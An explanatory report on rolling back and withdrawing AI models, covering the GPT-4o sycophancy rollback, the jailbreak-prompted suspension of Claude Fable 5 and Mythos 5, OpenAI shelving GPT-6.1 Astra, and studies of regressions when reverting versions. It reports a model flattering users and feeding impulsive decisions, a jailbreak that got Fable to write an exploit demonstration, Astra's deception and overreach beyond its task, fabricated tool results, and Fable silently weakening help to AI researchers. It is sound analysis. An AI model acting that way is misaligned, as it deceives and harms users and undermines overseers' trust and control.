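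For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. It made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI saw this as a risk to mental health. It had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

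OpenAI had some warning before the launch. A few of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were mostly worried about tone and style. Staff had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

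Google's engineers recommend giving a new release to a small share of users first, and OpenAI did so. But its trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the model's flattery could have improved the result. Such a trial would much more reliably catch a model that crashed or wrote broken code.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Sam Altman admitted soon after the launch that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. By Sunday 27 April, after watching user feedback and internal data for two days, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every ChatGPT conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version.

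The new instructions were a stopgap. OpenAI could change them in hours because they are only text, and it says they removed much of the harm. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, suggested that once post-training has made a model flattering, the tendency is in its weights, so instructions can reduce it but not remove it.

The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI says it needed to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Altman said paying users would have it later that day. Almost all users therefore had the faulty version for less than a week.

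The predecessor was the version of GPT-4o that had been serving everyone until that Thursday, which probably made it much easier to restore. An update changes a model's weights but usually not its size, so the old version could presumably run on the same chips with the same software. Users also didn't have to do anything, since they choose a model in ChatGPT by a name such as GPT-4o and OpenAI decides which version answers.

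Developers' programs that called the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` would have received the flattering model, because the alias followed the newest version in ChatGPT. Programs pinned to a dated GPT-4o snapshot should have avoided it. In the same week, OpenAI was recommending its GPT-4.1 models to developers who wanted a steadier model.

Users lost whatever the update had improved, because the improvements were part of the same weights as the flattery. OpenAI had said the new version was better at deciding what to remember and stronger in science and mathematics. The update was available for less than a week, so few people are likely to have built anything that depended on these improvements.

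OpenAI kept the older version in place while it worked on fixes. It described that version only as "more balanced", and earlier staff discussions suggest that it may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI also changed its rules for releases. Problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality could now stop a launch even when the metrics looked good, and new tests would measure sycophancy. OpenAI admitted that it had announced the April update poorly because it had expected the changes to be subtle. Some users must have noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly without knowing that OpenAI had changed it.

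### How Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came down

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same underlying model, so Fable's safeguards were what kept the general public from using the model's strongest hacking abilities. Mythos 5 went to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

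Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak* for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The fault was therefore in the safeguards. Unlike with GPT-4o, nobody had found a fault in the weights.

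Most of what followed happened on one Friday. The times below are US Eastern and come from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic, and Willison.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
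| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable in Anthropic's chat and coding products |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's requests to Fable through the API start to fail |

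The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before offering the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

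Anthropic chose to withdraw the models from everyone, although the government had required it only to cut off foreigners. A company that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept serving some of them. Anthropic removed the models about four and a half hours after receiving the letter, three days after releasing them.

All other Claude models stayed available. For most Fable users, the obvious model to return to was Claude Opus 4.8, which the API's error message recommended. It had been on sale for only 15 days, so many customers would still have been using it or would have tested it recently. The directive did not name Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had introduced in April, so Mythos 5 customers presumably still had access to it.

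### What the government, Amazon and Anthropic say

Administration officials say Anthropic could have avoided the order. One described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Politico, as cited by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. A senior official used the word "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

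An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company had promptly reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and that Jassy brought it up with officials during a scheduled call about something else. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or because the White House had asked. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

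Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want Fable to succeed. A deliberate attack on Anthropic is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is unknown whether Jassy expected his remarks to end in export controls.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, new frontier models could hardly be released. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's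 invitation and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask.

The sharpest disagreement is about the 1 pm call. Anthropic's side says officials demanded that it remove both models within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Officials say they wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or pause access, and the company brushed them off. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything.

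These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may well have been willing to work on a fix but unwilling to take its new model down that afternoon. Training and testing a new classifier takes much longer than 90 minutes, so in practice the government was asking for removal whichever version is right. Anthropic reasonably argued that the risk was small. But voluntarily pausing the model for a few days as a precaution would have caused little disruption, because customers had barely started using it, and might have let the company decide when to bring it back.

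The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an official saying that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that concern about Chinese access was a further motive. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, add that Anthropic had given Mythos to more foreign organisations than officials had first approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off one telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

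If these concerns mattered much to the government, even repairing Fable's safeguards immediately might not have prevented the order. The concerns would also help explain why the government left Opus 4.8 alone. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they were below Mythos's level.

### What users lost and where they went

Anthropic was to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web, but the directive ended that offer after three days, and many subscribers lost the model. Businesses that had started paying for Fable through the API lost it too. The security teams using Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose, because they used it to find weaknesses in important software before criminals did. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while others waited longer.

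The best public figures on where users went come from the routing service OpenRouter. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), a blog analysis, grouped OpenRouter's weekly traffic by developer. The third column is each developer's share multiplied by the total, both taken from the blog, and T stands for trillion.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (tokens) | Anthropic's traffic | Anthropic's share | GLM models' share |
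|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | 24T | 4.6T | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15, Fable released and disabled | 29T | 6.0T | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32T | 5.7T | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32T | 5.6T | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The blog concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of the market, mainly to the GLM models of the Chinese developer Z.ai, but it measures that loss from the week Fable came out. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points and its traffic rose by about 23%. Most people who had tried Fable therefore probably kept using Claude in some form, although these totals don't track individual customers.

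The rise of GLM is also weak evidence that the suspension drove users away. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with a permissive licence and a price about a tenth of Fable's, so the model would have attracted some traffic anyway. The zeros in the table can't be quite right, because the blog's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of the first week's traffic. OpenRouter's customers are also likely to switch more readily than most, because the service is designed to make switching easy. The insurer, whose programs are written for Claude, would be more likely to try Opus 4.8 first.

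Spending figures also suggest that most of Anthropic's business customers did not rely on Fable, the model it had to withdraw. In July, when Fable was available again, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models, according to data from the payment-card company Ramp that Willison reported. Sonnet 4.6 was second with 8.3%, and Fable was third. Willison attributes Fable's modest share to its price.

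The Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) says the company later told investors in its prospectus that government actions, including the June controls, could harm its business, and that such measures could damage its reputation whatever their outcome.

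### How the two models came back

For most of June, users had no return date to plan around. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but talks stalled two days later. On 18 June an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the models would return "in the coming days". The forecaster FutureSearch gave a median return date for Fable of 22 July, with an 80% range extending to the end of January 2027. Anyone deciding whether to rebuild an application around Opus 4.8 or wait had to choose between those two estimates.

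The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms the next day, while customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited somewhat longer. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

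The model came back with a stricter safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. The researchers' praise for the old safeguards supports Anthropic's view that Fable had not been especially easy to misuse, although Anthropic itself reported that praise.

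Some customers felt that Fable was worse after its return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that it now refused basic questions in biology and restricted more coding work. Subscribers could at first use it for only half of their weekly allowance and would have to pay separately after 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 12 July. A company that had tested its work on Fable in June would have been wise to test it again in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

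Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. With such a scale on 12 June, the two sides might have debated severity, which would have been more useful than debating whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

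### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI stopped before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

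The model did poorly on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely, in trying to finish a task, to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). After the GPT-4o rollback 17 months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to stop a launch, and in this case it acted on the warning.

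GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and its users carried on with it, so nobody outside OpenAI had to go back to an earlier model. They missed the improvements GPT-6.1 might have brought, but no application broke, no customer had to change a model name, and OpenAI did not have to move millions of people in a day. The insurer would have noticed only that a model it had been looking forward to did not arrive.

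Even careful developers will sometimes have to withdraw released models, because they can stop a model before release only for faults they have found by then. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak.

### The two withdrawals compared

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
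|---|---|---|
| Fault | Excessive flattery, in the weights | A jailbreak, in the safeguards |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The US government for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else |
| Release to decision | Three days after the update had reached everyone | Three days |
| Time to complete | About 24 hours | About four and a half hours |
| Predecessor | The previous version of GPT-4o | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8 |
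| Who moved the users | OpenAI | Mostly the users themselves |
| What users lost | Improvements in memory, science and mathematics | Access to both models for at least two weeks |
| How it ended | The older version stayed while OpenAI worked on fixes | The models returned, Fable with a stricter classifier |

Anthropic finished sooner partly because it only had to stop answering requests for two models, leaving customers to choose a replacement and edit their own code. OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT running for everyone while it changed the model version. A careful rollback therefore probably takes closer to a day than to four hours, at least when the old version was in full use the week before.

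The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a rollback can work on a very large scale. OpenAI returned a service with 500 million weekly users to its previous version in about a day, without users having to do anything. The Fable case shows that a predecessor can replace a much stronger model without an obvious collapse in use. Together, the two cases are strong evidence that developers can withdraw a popular model quickly.

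But both withdrawals happened under unusually easy conditions. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, advice to executives from the research firm Gartner, notes that Fable had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate impact on organisations. If the insurer had switched its letter-sorting to Fable on Wednesday and lost access to the model on Friday night, it would still have had its old instructions for Opus 4.8 on file, and staff would have remembered how to use them. Most firms had probably not switched at all.

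After a year, the same insurer might have rewritten its instructions several times, given the new model claims that Opus 4.8 couldn't handle, and moved the clerks who used to check the letters to other jobs. Changing the model name back would still take a minute, but reversing the other changes might take months. By then the developer could also have retired every version from before the fault.

The load on the predecessor would also be different. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 was already Anthropic's main model and Fable was new, so the customers returning to Opus 4.8 were probably few compared with those who had never left. If Anthropic had to withdraw a model that carried most of its traffic, it would have to find capacity for nearly all its customers on models that had served only a minority. The GPT-4o rollback moved a very large load, but onto a version that had carried the same load a few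 days earlier.

Three days is also too short to reveal some kinds of fault. Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o could see its flattery, and Amazon's researchers were looking for jailbreaks from the start. But a model that gave slightly wrong medical doses, or wrote code with a rare security hole, might do so for months before anyone traced the damage to it. Such faults are the most likely to force the withdrawal of a model that millions of systems already use, and neither case involved such a withdrawal.

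Gartner's advice is useful for such a withdrawal because it allows for jobs that cannot move to an older model. Gartner recommends that companies decide in advance which of their systems can use an approved alternative and which they should pause. Work that depended on the newest model's abilities may have to "fail back" to people, which is possible only if the company still employs people who know how to do it.

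## Whether the earlier version can do the newer one's work

When the insurer returns to Claude Opus 4.8 after months of sending its letters to Claude Fable 5.2, the older model may reject the request, answer in a way that the insurer's software doesn't expect, or be unable to do the task. A programmer can usually fix a rejected request in an afternoon, and better instructions can often fix an unexpected answer, but they can't make up for an ability the older model lacks.

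### Requests that the older model rejects

A program written for a newer model can fail on an earlier one if it uses features the developer has added since. According to Anthropic, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a reasoning setting called `between_tools`, so a program that uses it has to change the setting before calling most other models. Features the developer has removed cause errors when customers upgrade. For example, newer Claude models reject the temperature setting, so customers delete it when they upgrade, and the shortened request still works if they go back to an older model.

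Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that programmers made when a model they used was retired. Some programmers had to change more than the model's name, because the replacement rejected settings that the old model had accepted. About 7.5% of the changes mentioned settings of this kind. Nearly all of these programmers were upgrading, so the figure mostly counts settings that the newer model had dropped. It is little help in estimating how often settings added in a newer model would get in the way of a rollback.

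Input length can also be an obstacle. A firm that sends GPT-4.1 an entire archive of contracts, up to a million tokens, could not have sent the same request to GPT-4-32k, which took about 32,000. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 do not have this problem, because Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists a limit of a million tokens for Fable 5, and Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 the same limit. Opus 4.8 can also fetch web pages, which the newer Opus 5 cannot.

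Anthropic says older Claude models can't read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, though Fable 5.1 can read theirs. Unfinished work is therefore harder to hand back to an older model than new work. This doesn't affect the insurer, because each of its letters is a separate request. A programmer who loses Fable 5.1 halfway through a long job still has the files and the conversation, but the older model has to work out why Fable 5.1 made its choices.

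### Different answers to the same instructions

Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database searches, wrote its instructions for GPT-4-32k and refined them until every test passed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the company had to upgrade, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests with the same instructions and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer filled in what the old wording left out. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not process. The company rewrote its instructions with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

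Both models could evidently do the work, since GPT-4.1 needed only reworded instructions. Tripathi and colleagues did not test the new instructions on GPT-4-32k, but explicit rules would probably not have worsened its performance, so Tursio might have been able to return to it quite easily.

Instructions shortened for a newer model are a bigger worry. The news site gentic.news quotes Anthropic's warning that detailed procedures written for earlier models can make Fable 5's work worse, and advises users to replace them with a goal and a few limits. Suppose the insurer follows this advice and cuts a six-step procedure for sorting letters down to "label each letter by what the customer wants". If Opus 4.8 needed those steps, it would seem less able after a switch back than it was in spring, only because the insurer had deleted them.

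Saving the old instructions together with the name of the model they were written for costs nothing, and it removes much of this obstacle.

### What an average score hides

Suppose the insurer tries both models on 1,000 tasks, and the new model solves 900 and the old one 850. The full results show that the insurer would lose more by going back than the difference between these totals, which is 50 tasks, or five percentage points.

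| | New model solves | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Old model fails | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Going back to the earlier model breaks 80 tasks that were working and fixes 30 that were not. The average shows only the net loss of 50. The 30 fixes do little to make up for the failures for the insurer, because a customer whose urgent claim goes to the wrong department gains nothing when someone else's change of address is handled correctly.

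Researchers call a task that worked before a switch and fails after it a *negative flip*. They usually count negative flips for upgrades, and an upgrade has only 30 in this example. The number for going back follows from the upgrade figures. If *F* is the number of negative flips in the upgrade, *N* the number of tasks, and *a* the share that each model solves, then going back breaks

*B* = *F* + (*a*(new) − *a*(old)) × *N*

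tasks, which here is 30 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 80.

*B* must therefore be at least 50, the gap between the scores, and at most 150, the number of tasks the old model fails. The upper limit is especially useful to the insurer because finding it doesn't require running the new model. If Opus 4.8 labels 97% of this month's letters correctly, going back to it can break at most 3% of them.

### Experiments on switching versions

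*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023), an early study of commercial models, tested five OpenAI models on spotting abusive comments. It used two sets of comments and four wordings of the instructions, and treated every pair of models as a possible upgrade. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Going back to the earlier model would have raised accuracy in the combinations where it fell, so an earlier model can be better for a particular job.

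The failures also clustered in certain kinds of input. In one of the two sets, discussions among programmers, 90% of the negative flips were on abusive discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy separately for each kind of input. For the insurer, this would mean separate scores for typed letters, handwritten letters and other kinds.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared successive versions of small open-weight models after training each version on the task being tested. Llama 1 and Llama 2 scored almost the same at choosing the likeliest ending for a short description, 72.7% and 72.9%, but Llama 2 got 10.3% of all the items wrong that Llama 1 had got right. The team also trained an add-on that kept Llama 2 closer to Llama 1's answers, which reduced these new errors by about 40%.

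Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when two versions had similar scores. The pattern does not hold for going back, because a large gap in scores then guarantees many broken tasks. On school mathematics, upgrading from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised the score from 30.0% to 48.2% but broke 5.9% of the problems. Going back would break about 24% (the 18.2-point gain plus the 5.9%), which is half of the problems Phi 2 could solve.

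*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives enough detail to do this calculation for five pairs of open-weight models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The figures in the last column come from applying the formula to the paper's counts, so they are approximate.

| Older and newer model | Change in score (points) | Correct answers lost by upgrading | Correct answers lost by going back |
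|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) | 259 of 933 (28%) |
| Mistral v0.2, v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28%) | 288 of 880 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) | 428 of 1,308 (33%) |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27%) | 520 of 1,245 (42%) |
| Gemma 1.1, Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) | 643 of 1,306 (49%) |

In every pair, the newer model missed between 25% and 30% of the questions the older one had answered correctly. Going back loses a larger share of the newer model's correct answers when the gap between the two models is wider, reaching almost half for Gemma. These are small models answering hard questions without working through them first, and none got half of them right. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which another model could easily miss, so the percentages overstate how much ability was gained or lost.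 On easier school mathematics, one of the newer models missed only 2.6% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) is unusual in also measuring the effect of going back to an earlier model. Yu and colleagues asked models to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human judges. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from correct to incorrect, and moving back did the same to 21.8%. Yu and colleagues describe these as shares of the correct grades, but the figures are consistent with the models' accuracy only if they are shares of all the grades. Llama 3.1 graded less than 40% of the passages correctly, so moving back lost more than half of its correct grades.

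Going back can also help, depending on the instructions the model is given. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini with the same simple instructions, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on one set of passages and from 60% to 39% on another, and 28% of all grades went from right to wrong. Going back would correct those grades and make only about 7% wrong. When the model instead checked each passage against a list of questions, the same upgrade raised accuracy on both sets.

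Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort thousands of negative flips between Gemini Flash versions by cause, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. In 18% of the flips with the list of questions, the model reasoned soundly about the passage but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. A user could probably fix many of those with better instructions or a simple check.

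Versions released close together differed least. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke 2.3% of grades under the simple instructions, and moving back would break just under 3% by the formula.

The formula applies to models of any size, but the rates in these studies may not. Most of them come from small models, and none of the experiments tested a frontier model on a day's worth of programming. Flips in either direction must be rare on routine work that both versions do almost perfectly, but the rates could well be higher on difficult work.

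### How Fable 5 already hands work to Opus 4.8

When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 can handle it instead, so users can see an older model stand in for a newer one that is still available. In Anthropic's own products, the switch is automatic and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API have to turn this fallback on. Otherwise they receive an ordinary reply marked as a refusal, which a program that checks only for errors would miss.

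If a developer has switched it on, the handover works like this:

1. A classifier flags the request and stops Fable 5.
2. The API sends the same request to Opus 4.8.
3. Opus 4.8 answers, and the reply names it as the model that answered and marks where it took over.
4. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation usually go straight to Opus 4.8, which saves waiting for Fable 5 to refuse each one.

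When an answer is displayed as it is written, the classifier may step in halfway through. Opus 4.8 then continues from the text Fable 5 has already produced, so a single answer can come from both models, and some of Fable 5's score on a test may belong to Opus 4.8. Testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records which model served each answer. The software lists Opus 4.8 as the only substitute that Anthropic permits for Fable 5.

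The notices did not originally cover every request. At release, Anthropic had Fable 5 give less effective help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over the policy in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and said that these requests, too, would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Users were objecting to weaker answers that they could not recognise as weaker. A developer that quietly pointed an alias at an earlier model after a withdrawal would anger its customers in the same way, and they would not know to check their results.

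The routing is good evidence that Opus 4.8 can accept Fable 5's requests and continue its conversations. It is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.8 can do Fable 5's work, because the classifiers flag requests that look dangerous, many of which are easy. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests as well.

Sheng and Lu instead tried routing requests by difficulty, sending the old model the 10% on which the new one seemed most likely to fail. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one of their three cases, did not change in another, and fell by 0.3 points in the third because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have got right. Even when both versions are running, it is hard to tell which requests the older one should handle.

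The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the task. There was no gap on the task that led to the June suspension. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was arguing that Fable 5 had revealed nothing new. But Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A security team that had Mythos 5 for that reason could not expect Opus 4.8 to replace it.

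A benchmark score averages over tasks the earlier model can do and tasks it can't. If Fable 5 scores ten points higher than Opus 4.8 on a benchmark, at least ten in every hundred of its tasks are ones Fable 5 completes and Opus 4.8 fails, but the scores don't show which ones.

### Work that has to return to people

To decide which processes to deal with first after a model is withdrawn, Gartner recommends ranking them by how critical they are to the business, how much they do without supervision, how easily someone can reverse their mistakes, and how much they depend on that model. The ones to pause are those that can't tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or a different way of using tools.

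In cases where Gartner would hand work back to people, using a weaker model could be worse than using none. People check everything when they know the system is down, but they may keep trusting an older model that still produces plausible answers.

The staff time needed to cover for the older model depends on whether the insurer knows where that model fails. Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 letters a day, the older model gets 80 of them wrong, and a clerk needs three minutes to sort one. If the insurer knows that all 80 are handwritten claims, a clerk can sort them in four hours. If the failures could be anywhere, clerks have to check all 1,000 letters, which takes 50 hours a day. Scoring the model separately on each kind of letter, as Ma and colleagues recommend, might therefore save the insurer the work of about six clerks in an emergency.

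### How going back gets harder with use

The loss from going back grows as people give the new model work that the old one never did.

Suppose the insurer starts with 850 tasks, all of which the old model handles. A month later it has added 80 that only the new model can do, so going back would break 80 of 930, or 9%. By the end of the year it has added another 400, of which the old model can do only a quarter. Going back would now break 380 of 1,330, or 29%. Neither model has changed, and a benchmark would still show the same gap between them, because its tasks stay fixed while users keep choosing new ones.

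Longer tasks also widen the gap between the earlier model and the newer one. At Tursio, one customer question triggers an average of 33 model calls. Suppose the newer model gets each call right 99.9% of the time and the earlier one 99.5%. If errors are independent and a single mistake spoils the result, the newer model would get about 97% of 33-call questions right and the earlier one about 85%.

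| Steps in the task | New model succeeds | Old model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 33 | 96.8% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 36.7% |

Real models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the decline is usually gentler than this. But a difference too small to notice in a single answer can determine whether a 200-step job is worth attempting. People who trust a new model with longer jobs rely on the part of its ability that the old one lacks.

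The software around the model grows too. In Kim's data, programmers replacing a retired model added a median of 6 lines of code if the application only sent instructions and read the replies. The median was 63 lines for applications in which the model used tools and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. In a smaller set that two people had checked by hand, the simple applications needed 7 lines and the more complex types needed between 224 and 411. These programmers were moving to newer models, but someone going back would have to revise the same parts.

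Part of that software is the *harness*, the instructions and tools that let a model carry out a long task. *VERSE* (2026) tested ten harnesses that a program had improved for one model on a different model, and on average almost none of the benefit carried over. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in commands, still helped, but fixes for one model's quirks did not. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a harness developed with one small model for simulated household tasks also worked for two others, which succeeded 69% and 50% of the time after failing most tasks without it. Neither experiment involved returning to an earlier model, but they suggest that a company should keep general fixes separate from those written for one model's habits, so that it can remove the model-specific ones when it switches.

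Few companies seem likely to do this work quickly. Among the programmers in Kim's study who replaced a model only after its shutdown, 9% did so within a week and 27% within a month. Some of those applications were probably not in active use, and a business would hurry more. But these programmers had received notice, unlike users of a withdrawn model, and they usually had a recommended replacement. The insurer's saved instructions for Opus 4.8 would cover only the letters it sorted before upgrading.

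## Whether the earlier version is safer

An earlier version that does the work well is still a poor replacement if it has the fault that led to the newer model's withdrawal. A fault can exist long before anyone discovers it, so the earlier version may have it too, though people tend to assume otherwise when the trouble comes to light after the new model's release. Whether going back removes the fault depends on where it came from.

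| Source of the fault | Effect of going back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the latest version | Removes the fault | The extra flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update |
| Data, methods or weights that both versions share | Leaves the fault in place | Invented tool results from Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models |
| A new ability that people can misuse | Removes the danger together with the ability | Claude Mythos 5.1's skill at hacking |
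| The safeguards around the weights | Can make things better or worse | The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 |

A fault can belong in more than one row, and a developer that has to decide within hours may not know which row applies.

### Faults that arrive with an update

The GPT-4o rollback mostly removed the update's sycophancy, though perhaps not completely. OpenAI wrote that the training score the update weakened "had been holding sycophancy in check", so the tendency was presumably there before the update. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not measured the difference between the versions. It trusted the older one because people had used it without an outcry. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make flattery worse in some cases, and restoring the old weights does not remove that memory.

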